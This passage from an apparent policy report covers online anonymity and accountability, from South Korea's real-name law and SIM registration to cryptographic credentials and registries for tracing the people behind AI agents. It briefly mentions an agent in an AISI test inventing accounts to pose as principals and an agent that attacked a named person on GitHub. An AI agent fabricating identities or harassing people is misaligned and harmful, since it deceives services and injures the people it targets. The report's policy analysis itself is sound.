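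Many South Koreans blamed malicious comments for a series of celebrity suicides, and a law to curb such comments had bipartisan support, as Lee reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (2012). The law took effect in July 2007 and first covered 35 websites: portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government extended it to any site with at least 100,000 daily users, which raised the number of sites covered to 153.

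The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5*, the 2012 ruling that ended the scheme, explains how it worked. On most sites the steps were roughly these:

1. The user entered a name and a resident registration number, which the state gives to every citizen.
2. A credit-rating agency checked the details for the site.
3. The user posted, usually under a nickname. The law didn't require the site to show readers the real name.
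4. The site kept the identity record until six months after the post came down. If the post stayed up, the site might keep the record forever.

This was a simple form of identity escrow, in which a third party can reveal who is behind a pseudonym. The conditions for disclosure were loose. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023), written by an expert witness in the case against the law, says that investigators obtained the identities behind several million web pages a year without a warrant or notice to the authors.

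### A small drop in abuse

The regulator classed 13.9% of comments as malicious in 2007, and the share fell by only 0.9 percentage points in 2008, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012).

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, looked more closely at two discussion forums. One used nicknames, while the other, run by a newspaper, already showed real names, so the law should have changed little there. They searched for 34 swear words in posts from the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and repeated the search for mid-2006, when there was no law.

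| Share of posts with swear words | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Swearing on the nickname forum fell by more than a quarter in 2007, after rising over the same weeks a year earlier. This suggests that the law had an effect, though it isn't clear that it made anyone more polite. Cho and Kim also followed 199 people who had sworn there in the month before the law. About 32% of them swore again in the following month, compared with 30% of a similar group in 2006. The overall fall may therefore have come partly from a change in who was posting.

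The study also doesn't isolate the effect of verification, because most large Korean sites had already checked their members' identities at sign-up. For existing members, the law mainly made it more obvious that someone could trace them.

Another study, *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012), called the policy a partial success because it had kept public support. Public support does not show whether the rule reduced abuse.

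### The breach and the ruling

In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld in South Korea, a country of about 50 million people. A Korean newspaper quoted in Silicon Valley Watcher's *Google refuses Korean real names policy* said such companies attracted thieves because they kept names, registration numbers, birth dates, addresses and phone numbers together for at least five years. According to Open Net, the breaches of 2011 and 2012 together exposed more records than the country had people.

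The law wasn't solely to blame for the breaches, since portals had collected this information before the law existed. But the breaches undermined the law, because a troll could use a stolen name and registration number to pass the check as somebody else. At the time, Koreans couldn't change their numbers after a leak.

On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down. The judges accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim, but noted that the regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. Korean users had also moved to foreign sites. YouTube had switched off uploads for its Korean setting in 2009 rather than verify users, who could get around the block by choosing another country. Facebook and Twitter were exempt, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012).

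The court weighed several harms against this doubtful benefit. People unsure of what the law prohibited would probably stay silent. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number couldn't post on sites that relied on one. The stored records could leak, and the rule treated every citizen as a potential wrongdoer.

The court also thought the authorities had less restrictive options, such as tracing network addresses, removing posts and making abusers pay damages. Abusers can evade address tracing by using someone else's computer, but the court replied that they can also evade verification by using someone else's name. This reply is weaker than it sounds because one may be easier than the other, although the breaches had made it much easier to use someone else's name.

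South Korea kept some identity checks. In December 2022 the same court voted five to four to uphold them for message boards run by public institutions, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### Three kinds of name at the Huffington Post

The American news site the Huffington Post changed its comment rules twice in seven months, which let researchers compare three arrangements:

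- Until December 2013, people could comment under any name and easily switch to another.
- New users then had to verify their accounts through Facebook, but they could still show a made-up name.
- From June 2014, comments appeared under people's Facebook names and pictures.

For *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (2020), Moore, Fredheim and colleagues collected 45 million comments on more than 50,000 articles and scored each comment for "cognitive complexity", a rough measure of how much reasoning it contains. A program counted the words that affect the score. Long words and words such as "because", "perhaps" and "should" raise it, while negations and words such as "absolutely" lower it.

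Among 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, the average score rose by 0.24 points. For comparison, government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament differ by 0.32 points on a similar measure. Scores then fell when Facebook names appeared, so they were highest under lasting pseudonyms. The fall is less certain, because Moore and colleagues could follow only 8,805 people into the last period, all of whom had already chosen to show their Facebook profiles. The site may also have changed how it moderated comments.

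Moore and colleagues suggest that people write differently when their friends might be reading. On Facebook, people may talk to friends about their opponents instead of arguing with the opponents directly.

Facebook could probably have identified many of the people behind the successful pseudonyms. The change for trolls was that getting a new account after a ban became harder. The study therefore supports Friedman and Resnick's argument for names that are hard to replace, but it provides little evidence on whether a company should know who holds them. South Korea's nickname forum had a similar arrangement after 2007 and also improved modestly.

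### Why better comments don't mean less harassment

A comment such as "Perhaps she should reconsider speaking, because I know which school her children attend" (an invented example) would score well for complexity even though it is a threat. Moore and colleagues say clearly that their measure doesn't capture respect. Counting swear words would also miss the threat, since the comment contains none.

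Averages also hide the worst cases. If a forum gets a million comments a month and 50 of them threaten one woman, the threats could double without visibly changing the forum's average. If her attacker moved to email, those threats wouldn't appear in a study of public comments.

Real names may not restrain people who believe they are in the right. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, studied 532,197 comments on a German petition site, where people could publish their names or hide them from other users. Commenters who published their names were slightly more aggressive than the 29% who hid them, as measured by a list of 1,481 offensive words. Rost and colleagues argue that many aggressive commenters think they are defending a moral rule and have nothing to be ashamed of, and that named critics are more persuasive than anonymous ones.

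This is useful evidence against the idea that people attack others only because nobody can see who they are. But the effect was small, and the study can't show that publishing a name makes anyone more aggressive, because angrier people may be more willing to sign. The site asked even its "anonymous" users for a name and address, so the results don't show how people behave when they expect nobody to find them. Only 4% of the petitions were aimed at an individual, and the rest targeted organisations such as companies and governments, so someone who signs an insult to a royalty-collection society might still hide their name when threatening a neighbour.

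### Registering phone cards

A prepaid SIM card connects a phone to the network without a contract, so its buyer can stay anonymous unless the law requires identification. According to GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*, some 160 governments require it. The seller checks an identity document, and in some countries takes fingerprints, so the phone company can link the number to a person. Police investigating a fraud can then ask the company who registered the number that was used.

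GSMA, which represents mobile operators, says it knows of no empirical evidence that SIM registration directly reduces crime. Its members have to carry out the checks, so they have an interest in saying this, but ISS Africa's *More questions than answers* reaches the same conclusion. The European Commission asked EU countries for evidence in 2012 and found no benefit to criminal investigations, according to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*.

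Registration may work without anyone having measured its effect properly. A country that registers every line at once has no unregistered group for comparison, and criminals may change their methods at the same time for other reasons.

Criminals can also buy cards that are already registered to someone else. GSMA warns that strict rules may create an underground market in stolen and fraudulently registered cards, and Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration* points out that a criminal can ask another person to buy one. That person serves as a straw principal, and the criminal need only pay for the card. ISS Africa found that Tanzania's law didn't provide for cancelling a registration as soon as the holder's death was certified, which leaves dead people's names available too.

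Registration could still raise the price of an anonymous SIM card. That would matter more to a robocaller who fills a SIM box with hundreds of them than to a kidnapper who needs one.

The registers themselves can leak. Privacy International lists a leak of 1.3 billion SIM registrations in Indonesia, several for every inhabitant.

### Mexico tries again

Mexico introduced SIM registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. An official assessment had found that it didn't help to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted, according to a GSMA report that Statewatch quotes. A later register would have required fingerprints, iris scans and facial recognition, but the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional, as Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?* notes.

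Mexico's current attempt links each phone line to its owner's CURP, a national identity code. The government hopes to reduce fraud, extortion and "virtual kidnapping", in which a caller pretends to be holding a relative hostage. El Imparcial's *Hasta 24 millones de líneas celulares quedarían suspendidas en México* (2026) reported in June that up to 24 million lines could lose service during the year. According to ejecentral's *CRT niega prórroga para registrar celulares* (2026), suspensions began on 15 August, but suspended phones can still make emergency calls.

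The first round of disconnections cut off about 2.5 million lines, most of which presumably did not belong to extortionists. El Financiero's *¿'Rebelión’ en el registro de líneas móviles?* (2026) reported that the regulator expected to reconnect roughly the same number within days, and that customers had complained of faults in the operators' registration systems.

The new register also contains errors. Some people found unfamiliar numbers registered under their CURP, and the regulator told them to cancel the numbers at once to avoid legal trouble, according to El Imparcial's *¿Detectaste números desconocidos en tu CURP?* (2026). If an extortionist uses such a number, the police will first investigate the wrong person.

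Mexico has, perhaps by accident, created a good opportunity to measure how registration affects crime. It staggered the registration deadlines by the last digit of the phone number, starting with 0. That digit has nothing to do with whether a line's owner is a criminal, so researchers could compare extortion calls from numbers ending in 0 with calls from numbers whose deadlines came later. Criminals might switch to numbers with later deadlines, which would exaggerate the benefit, but the switch would still show that registration affected them. No such comparison appears to have been published.

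### The case for anonymity

In a 2015 report, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that anonymity gives people a private space in which to form opinions and look for information. He thought it mattered most to those whom a government or community might punish, such as dissidents, journalists and members of minorities. Kaye accepted that states may restrict anonymity for a legitimate purpose, but only by measures that are necessary and proportionate. He urged them not to make identification a condition of using online services, and not to require SIM registration.

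A name also reveals more than it once did. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a full name on social media as an index to a huge, permanent store of information about its owner. Someone who signs a letter to a local newspaper accepts that the neighbours may recognise the name, but online a stranger can use the same name to find the person's employer and family photographs.

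Fear of exposure is hard to measure because nobody records the comments people decide not to write. On the nickname forum Cho and Kim studied, daily posts fell from 462 to 388 in the three weeks after the law, while the number of people posting barely changed. Posting rose again within six months, as a presidential election approached. The Huffington Post lost most of its commenters over two years, but many of the missing accounts may have belonged to trolls.

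Better evidence comes from a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, which found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after the June 2013 revelations about American surveillance, although reading the articles was legal. The study was about reading and surveillance, not speech and real-name rules, but it suggests that people avoid lawful activity when they think someone is keeping a record.

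### Victims who can't find their attackers

Victims of anonymous harassment have the opposite complaint. The attacker knows the victim's name, and often her workplace, while she knows nothing about him. Moore and colleagues quote the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote about a forum where anonymous men humiliated women. She argued that the men's power depended on avoiding responsibility in the real world while making sure the women suffered there.

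Moore's *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation* gives the example of a teenager from a repressive religious community. Anonymity lets him talk about his sexuality, but it also lets other people respond with abuse that may silence him.

Courts can already unmask an anonymous speaker once a victim produces evidence of a serious wrong, but they can't make a company reveal a name it never collected. A company that collects everyone's name holds the kind of database that thieves stole from Nate and Cyworld, and a stalker could use a leaked copy to find a victim's new address.

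Closing the attacker's account may stop the abuse without revealing his name, but it doesn't compensate the victim or let her find out whether the man threatening her lives on her street.

### When an agent speaks for someone

Much of the case for anonymity also applies to people who use agents. A nurse who uses an agent to report unsafe conditions at her hospital might fear punishment. If the agent has to name her, she may not send the report. Moore's teenager might likewise avoid using an agent to look for a support group.

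An agent's records could reveal even more than a commenter's. Suppose a man's agent uses one identifier to book a clinic appointment, ask a lawyer about divorce and apply for jobs. Anyone who obtained the logs of all three services could link these activities to one person, even without knowing his name. A leak that connected the identifier to his name would then show that all three were his.

Some of the arguments for anonymous speech fail when one person runs thousands of agents, since a right to speak without giving a name doesn't imply a right to pose as many people. The Korean court valued anonymous speech partly because it lets citizens of every class and age contribute to public opinion on equal terms. Someone who posts as 1,000 citizens defeats that purpose, because readers may think that 1,000 people agree with him, and the views of real people become harder to find. Rost and colleagues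 raised a similar worry about waves of online outrage, which may come from bots or paid commenters.

The court's preference for removing abuse afterwards also depends on the amount of abuse. If 1,000 agents each post ten insults a day about the same woman, and each insult takes her five minutes to report, she would need over 800 hours to report one day's posts. Suing the operator would be more efficient, but she would first have to identify them.

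Lasting pseudonyms would help less with AI agents than they did at the Huffington Post. A person with one account may care about its reputation, but an operator with 1,000 accounts can lose a few every day without much harm. Agents can also write polite, well-reasoned comments in any quantity, so a forum could score very well for cognitive complexity with hardly any people taking part.

Friedman and Resnick's solution, one pseudonym per person in each community, would address the false crowd more directly than a real-name rule. The teenager could still use one name with his classmates and another in the support group, but the solution would do nothing about a single agent that sends a single threat.

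## Credentials that hide the user

A person who looks at several airline websites reveals little more than an interest in flying. Flanagan compares this with telling an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the person to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that received the whole instruction would learn about the customer's health, budget and career plans. Flanagan points out that nobody involved in the booking needs all of that information. The agent does have to know it, however, and any request it sends may reveal some of it.

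If an agent gives the same persistent identifier to an airline, a clinic and a recruiter, anyone who obtains their records can join them into one profile of the user. South (2025) acknowledges in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that the traceability auditors need would also allow detailed profiles of people's behaviour. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. Leaving the identifier off may not help much, since South thinks websites could end up restricting anonymous agents and giving identified ones fuller access.

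Safety checks could expose even more about the user, because an issuer that certifies how an agent will behave, as well as who owns it, may have to see the agent's instructions and stored notes, including whatever the user has told it about illnesses or relationships. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring identifiers only from agents that companies and governments run. But a spammer could then claim to be running a personal agent, and a website would have trouble proving otherwise.

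Four cryptographic designs try to hide the user while still giving services some control: pairwise pseudonyms, anonymous credentials, rate-limited tokens and group signatures.

### A different name at each service

A pairwise pseudonym is a lasting name that an agent uses with only one service. In a typical design, a registry checks who the principal is, then combines the principal's record number, the service's name and a secret key to produce a code, perhaps "a7f3" for an airline and "91cc" for a clinic. Each service can recognise a returning agent and block it. The airline and the clinic can't match their records by these codes, but the registry can because it has the key.

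The August 2026 workshop that Hadfield and colleagues describe based its agent registry on such pseudonyms. Services would choose how much to check, and the details in escrow would be disclosed only through due process of law. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start on this with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation or a new government body. They also want the system to handle agents that copy themselves, merge with others or exist for only 20 milliseconds.

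This would help a service deal with repeat offenders, and it could help a fraud victim find a defendant. Its protection of privacy is less certain. The comparison with a licence plate suits tracing better than privacy, because a car shows the same plate to every camera. The agent's profile could also include its "intent", a description of what it is trying to achieve. A service that asked for this would get some of the information Flanagan worries about.

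The registry might learn even more, because it can record where everyone's agents go if services query it before each transaction. It could then build the profile that the airline and the clinic couldn't. Hadfield and colleagues recognise this risk in central registries and want clear limits on what data anyone collects and uses. But they leave open what a victim would have to prove, which country's courts would decide and whether the principal could object first. American courts already give anonymous speakers a chance to object in defamation cases, and a registry could adopt a similar rule.

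### Proving that a verified principal exists

An agent can use an anonymous credential to prove a fact about its principal without revealing a persistent identifier. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) traces the idea to the cryptographer David Chaum in 1985. For example, if a forum admits only agents with a verified principal, an agent could use such a credential to prove that its principal is verified.

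1. An issuer checks the user's identity and signs a credential, which stays on the user's device.
2. When the agent visits the forum, its software produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the forum that the software holds a validly signed credential, without showing the credential itself.
3. On the next visit, the software produces a fresh proof, which the forum can't link to the old one.

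The issuer knows whom it verified but not where they use their credentials. The forum learns only that some verified person is behind the agent. Even if the issuer and the forum pool their records, they can't tell from the proofs which person it was.

This would keep out an agent that invents its own principals, as the agent in AISI's test invented accounts, unless the agent stole a credential. By itself, though, this wouldn't limit the number of messages. One verified person could send a million, and the forum couldn't distinguish them from a million people sending one each.

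### Tokens that run out

With rate-limited tokens, the issuer checks the user once and hands over a fixed number of tokens, and the agent uses one for each request. A website accepts a token only if the issuer's signature is valid and nobody has used that token there before. Cloudflare suggests that the company running the agent could check the user's account and allow, for example, 100 tokens an hour.

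The issuer has to sign each token without seeing it, or it could recognise the token later. A blind signature makes this possible. In the toy version of RSA from the first section, the public key was (3, 33), the private key was 7, and the signature on the message "4" was 16. A user can get that signature without showing the issuer the 4:

1. The user picks a secret number, 8, and cubes it to get 512. Multiplying by 4 gives 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. The user sends the 2.
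2. The issuer signs the 2 by raising it to the 7th power, which gives 128. Dividing by 33 leaves 29, which the issuer sends back.
3. The user looks for a number that leaves 29 after multiplying by 8 and dividing by 33. The answer is 16, since 8 × 16 = 128.

The user now has a valid signature on 4, while the issuer has seen only 2 and 29. If the website later shows the issuer the 4 and its signature, 16, the issuer can't tell which customer they belong to, because for every customer's request there is a possible secret number that would connect it to them. A real token contains a long random number instead of a 4.

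A simple token works only once, and an issuer can't cancel the tokens it has already given a user without cancelling everybody's. Engineers are developing two alternatives at the IETF.

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) let a user use one credential up to a set number of times at each website, without the websites being able to link those uses. In Cloudflare's tests, a server took about 1.35 milliseconds to issue a credential good for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens of the faster kind. But checking each use takes longer, and an issuer can't revoke an ARC credential either.

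Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) contain a hidden balance. With each request, the user's software proves that the balance is high enough, and the website returns an updated credential with less credit. If the balance is 12, the software proves that it knows the binary digits of 12, which are 1100, without revealing them. A negative balance has no such digits, so an overspent credential fails. A website that suspects an attack can deduct more credit or refuse to return an updated credential, which stops the user without identifying them.

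### Signatures that an outsider can trace

Tokens can stop a flood of messages, but they don't identify who is responsible for a particular one. With group signatures, which Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, signers are anonymous but can be identified in exceptional cases.

1. A group manager checks the user's identity and issues a membership key.
2. The user's agent signs a message with that key. It attaches the membership number in encrypted form, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden number is the right one.
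3. The forum checks the signature with one public key for the whole group, and learns only that a member signed.
4. If the message turns out to be a threat, the victim takes it to an "opener", who can decrypt the number. The group manager then looks up the name.

An opener who is corrupt, careless or under pressure could unmask anyone. The designers can therefore split the opening key among n parties so that any k of them must act together. A straight line shows how this works for two out of three. Suppose the key is 7, and the designers draw the line y = 7 + 3x. They give a court the point (1, 10), a privacy regulator (2, 13) and a civil liberties group (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point alone fits lines that cross anywhere. (Real systems use remainders, as RSA does, and a curve instead of a line if three or more parties must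 agree.)

Suppose any three of five openers can together unmask a user, and each has a 5% chance of abusing its share or losing it to a thief. If these failures are independent, the chance that at least three openers fail is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single opener. But openers that run the same software or are subject to the same government may well fail together.

### Fifty agents and a hundred messages

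Dana runs 50 agents that answer gardening questions on a forum. The forum wants to limit each person to 100 messages a day, however many agents they run. One day Dana's agents send 100 messages, including one threat.

| Design | What the forum sees | What the issuer or registry sees | What an opener can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise pseudonym, one per person | One regular visitor, who sent 100 messages including the threat | Dana's name and her pseudonym at the forum | The registry can name Dana |
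| Anonymous credential alone | 100 messages from agents with verified principals, and no way to stop the 101st | Dana's name | There is no opener |
| Rate-limited tokens | 100 messages, each within somebody's limit | Dana's name and the fact that she collected her allowance | There is no opener |
| Group signature | 100 messages from group members, and no way to count Dana's | Dana's name | Dana's key signed the threat |

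If the registry gave each of Dana's agents its own pseudonym instead of giving one to Dana, the forum would treat them as 50 unrelated users and let them send 5,000 messages in total.

Dana could give each agent two single-use tokens, but her 100 tokens would have to cover every website that accepts them. With ARC, she would get another 100 uses at a second forum. Her software could assign two numbered uses to each agent, and the forum would reject a number if a second agent tried to use it. ACT would be slower. Each message produces the updated credential needed for the next, so agents sharing a credential would have to take turns.

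A forum that wanted both a limit and a way to trace threats could require a token and a group signature with every message. The openers could then trace the threat without opening the other 99 messages. But they would learn only that it was signed with Dana's key, and she might reply that someone had hijacked the agent.

### One credential per person

A limit per person works only if one person can't collect many credentials. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. Each issuer gives a person at most one. When the holder signs up for a service, the credential produces a pseudonym specific to that service, and it produces the same one if the holder signs up again. The service can therefore limit how many accounts the holder opens, and a suspended user can't simply return under a new name.

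This credential is close to Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier, and it deals most directly with false crowds. Adler and colleagues mention the US government's 2017 consultation on internet rules, which received nearly 18 million comments from bots. If the consultation had accepted only one comment per credential, sending those comments would have required the credentials of millions of people.

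The holder could also delegate the credential to an agent. In an example from the paper, an anonymous marketplace has trouble with agents whose supposed owners may not exist, so it starts asking for personhood credentials. Buyers can then tell which agents have a real person behind them. A person who doesn't deal with harm their agent causes risks suspension.

Adler and colleagues assume that an AI system can't enrol in person or forge strong cryptography. They want several issuers so that no single organisation can decide who counts as a person, although this weakens the limit on each user. If a forum accepts five issuers, Dana could have five accounts and send 500 messages a day. Adler and colleagues accept this because their target is large-scale deception.

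The largest existing system of this general kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises. It announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, while a rival, Proof of Humanity, had only about 17,000 members in 2022. World also offers tools that let an agent show that a person is behind it. A count of sign-ups doesn't show how often people use their credentials, or whether websites that accept them have less fraud. (Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind World. Adler and Hitzig listed OpenAI as their affiliation, but the paper says that it doesn't endorse any particular system.)

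### Websites that vouch for their users

Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, argues that websites only need to limit how much each visitor does and don't need to know whether the visitor is a person. To set that limit, they need each visitor to have something an attacker can't easily copy, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing.

Mozilla is working on Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT. TechSpot reported in June 2026 that Cloudflare was developing the system with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Suppose a man pays for a VPN, a service that hides his network address, and sends an agent to a news site for the first time.

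1. The VPN company has given his browser an endorsement, which says in effect that he is a paying customer.
2. The browser trades the endorsement for a credential from the news site. It proves that the endorsement came from a company the site trusts, without showing which.
3. The agent presents the credential as it reads. The site can raise or lower the hidden allowance, but it can't link one visit to the next.

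An agent that misbehaves uses up its user's allowance, so the user has a reason to control it. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, a technical draft of the system by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), says that the user "bears the consequences for the agent's actions" without revealing their identity to the site. The site can't tell from the credential alone whether the agent or the user is reading.

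When the endorser is hidden, a news site that trusts both the VPN company and a free email provider can't give the VPN customers a larger starting allowance, because doing so would reveal who had vouched for them. Everyone has to start at the level that suits the weakest endorser. Rescorla and Barnes would usually let the site see which organisation vouched for a bot, so the site could set different limits for each one. This reveals slightly more about the bot but makes a careless endorser easier to notice.

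None of this is ready for general use. Cloudflare's 2025 demonstration gave an agent three credits, which it could use to look at a pizza menu. Mozilla says the whole system still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis, and Rescorla and Barnes say much the same about their draft.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) reports that billions of the older single-use tokens are already used each day, mainly for privacy relays, which hide people's network addresses. This is good evidence that the cryptography works at scale, but little evidence about whether tokens would reduce abuse by agents.

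### Rented and stolen credentials

A spammer can get around a per-person limit by renting other people's credentials. If the limit is 100 messages a day and each message earns the first section's illustrative profit of a tenth of a cent, a rented credential would earn the spammer 10 cents a day, or $3 a month. Some people might rent theirs out for less than that, but a spammer who wanted to send a million messages a day would need 10,000 such people. The limit is therefore a fairly serious obstacle to spam, but it hardly affects a fraudster with a single large target, who needs only one credential.

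Adler and colleagues expect some people to trade credentials, as some already trade verified bank accounts. They propose short expiry periods and regular checks that the original holder still has the credential. They also argue that a dating fraudster with one verified profile will do less harm than one with hundreds.

Agents make this problem harder because people have to hand their credentials to software, and a service can't easily tell the holder's own agent from a stranger's. Unlinkability also removes a common warning sign. A bank may notice that someone has used the same login in Ohio and Lagos within an hour, but a forum that can't link two uses of a credential can't notice this. South suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, which at least limits the damage, since a thief could make only 20 purchases with a credential good for 20.

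Users can also cooperate to exceed a limit that applies separately at each site. If Alice uses only one forum and Bob uses only another, each can lend the other their unused allowance on the forum they don't use. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge this and add that a bot can collect several credentials if registration is cheap and the checks are weak.

### Clues that cryptography doesn't hide

An unlinkable credential doesn't make the request anonymous. Suppose an agent asks an airline for a flight to Leeds before ten on Tuesday, with space for a particular model of wheelchair. If it also asks a hotel for a room that fits the same wheelchair that night, the two companies could probably match the requests. Once the agent pays by card, the airline also knows the customer's name.

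Cloudflare lists network addresses, cookies, account details and timing among the other ways to link visits. If Dana collects 100 tokens at nine o'clock and 100 messages reach the forum a minute later, the issuer and the forum could together reasonably guess that the messages are hers. Schlesinger and colleagues leave the user's software to disguise the content, timing and rate of an agent's requests. That is reasonable from an engineering standpoint, but few users will know whether their software does it well.

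Anonymity also depends on how many people hold the same credential. If only three do, proving that one of them sent a message narrows the search to those three. A dishonest issuer could single out each person by signing every credential with a different key. Rescorla and Barnes point to methods for checking that everyone receives the same key.

Agents could avoid some of this by making less specific requests. An agent could download all of Tuesday's flights and apply the medical and price limits on the user's own device, so the airline never saw them. The airline would have to handle more traffic, and this wouldn't work for a wheelchair space that the airline has to reserve.

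### Powerful issuers and people without documents

Whoever issues credentials can refuse to give them to someone. Mozilla mainly objects that Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, require users to have a device under the manufacturer's control. If websites everywhere required these tokens, people would need expensive hardware from one of a few companies to use the web. Mozilla's answer is PACT, which would let any website vouch for its users and let each site choose whom to trust.

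Rescorla and Barnes point out that registering would be easiest for bots if there were only a few organisations, since each one requires a separate application. Websites may also prefer a short list. They can't see which endorser vouched for a badly behaved visitor, so Mozilla worries that cautious sites will trust only established endorsers. Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports, which a system could add up to show how much abuse came through each endorser without exposing any individual user. If this worked, a small new endorser could earn trust. But having more endorsers would also mean more allowances for anyone who collected endorsements from several.

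ARC and ACT currently favour large companies because the issuer and the website must share a private key. For example, only sites behind Cloudflare can accept a credential that Cloudflare issued. Cloudflare says versions without this restriction are possible but cost more to run.

Issuers that relied on government documents would shut out people without them, as banks do. Adler and colleagues recommend issuers that accept other kinds of evidence, and hope these credentials could help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity. Mozilla proposes a fallback in which visitors without an endorsement would solve a puzzle or create an account, as they do now, so nobody would be worse off. However, Mozilla says that bots now solve such puzzles faster and more reliably than people do. Spammers would use the fallback too, so the site would have to make the fallback allowance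 very small, and the same limit would apply to honest people without endorsements.

Voluntary credentials may not stay voluntary. Adler and colleagues expect agents with trustworthy principals to prove that they have them, which would make agents without proof look suspicious. That argument is convincing, but the suspicion would also fall on people who stay unverified because they fear their government or distrust the issuer. Cloudflare warns that a system that lets people prove things can end up requiring them to. It suggests stopping if people can no longer access the web with a device or browser they built themselves.

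### When the victim needs a name

Cloudflare says that a system can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. "Accountable" here means that an abuser loses access to a website, and a victim usually wants more. Rescorla and Barnes say that their system doesn't support deny lists or audits of a bot's behaviour.

No plausible daily limit would have stopped MJ Rathbun's single attack on Shambaugh. A personhood credential might have let GitHub keep the operator from returning with another agent, but Shambaugh still wouldn't have known whom to sue. Adler and colleagues concede that holding a principal liable requires identifying that principal, which their credential doesn't do. But they argue that the threat of suspension still gives people a reason to supervise their agents, and that some services will need a fuller system that names the principal.

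A registry or a group signature could supply the user's name, but an honest user has to trust the people who can reveal it. The nurse who wants an agent to report unsafe conditions might worry that her hospital will accuse her of defamation and persuade three of the five openers to unmask her. Untraceable tokens would protect her better, but they would protect a harasser equally well, because the nurse and the harasser each send only one message and the forum can't tell them apart in advance.

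## China's national identity layer for agents

Chinese state bodies have built a national system that lets courts and law-enforcement agencies identify an agent's principal, but two government agencies each hold half of the information needed to do so. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "split-knowledge binding". It is a form of identity escrow, as South Korea's real-name law was.

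Yifan He and three colleagues, who wrote the account, are insiders. Yifan He founded and runs Red Date Technology, a Hong Kong company that helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The other three work for the State Information Center (SIC), the joint venture's majority owner; the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the agents' addresses; and the state body that manages company registration data. They disclose these interests and advise readers to weigh their account accordingly. Outsiders can't check most of it because the system is closed.

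Their July 2026 paper contains no data from use. They expected a public launch between July and September 2026, but as of early December there appears to be no public report of a launch and no later version of the paper with measurements. The launch may have been delayed or attracted little notice. They have promised to report how many agents people bind, how much misuse they observe and how often the authorities trace someone, though some figures may stay secret because they are government data. They also promise not to treat a low number of traces as proof of deterrence, since a system that hardly anyone used would also produce few traces.

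### Two other Chinese projects

On 26 June 2026 China's market regulator announced seven national standards for connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026. They cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find one another, interact and use tools. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the regulator wants one identity framework for all agents. The standards set out how companies can make agents compatible. He and colleagues describe a particular service that verifies an agent's principal, but they don't explain how it fits with the standards.

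The standards are further along, with more than 50 companies already piloting them in June, according to Securities Times' *智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯*. CCTV News' *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reported that officials had issued over 2,000 identity codes to agents in important industries by the following month. That figure doesn't show whether the codes have helped anyone trace a fraud.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, runs another network, which registers agents, verifies their identities and helps them find each other. Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reported that a centre in Xiamen began trial operation on 18 September, after one in Beijing. CAICT has since invited outside companies and researchers to apply, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. Neither report connects this network to He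 and colleagues' system, so its opening isn't evidence that theirs has launched.

### How a person binds an agent

Suppose Wei, an invented user, wants an agent to sell second-hand bicycles online.

1. Wei opens SIC's app, which sends her to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry checks who she is, partly by scanning her face.
2. The ministry tells SIC that she is a real, verified person and gives it a reference number, say 5519. It doesn't give SIC her name. The number is always the same for Wei at SIC, but any other organisation that uses the service gets a different one.
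3. SIC issues Wei a personal identifier, which also contains no name.
4. Wei installs SIC's software on her own computer. Her agent generates a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which SIC records next to her personal identifier.
5. SIC signs a credential linking the two, and CNNIC gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.
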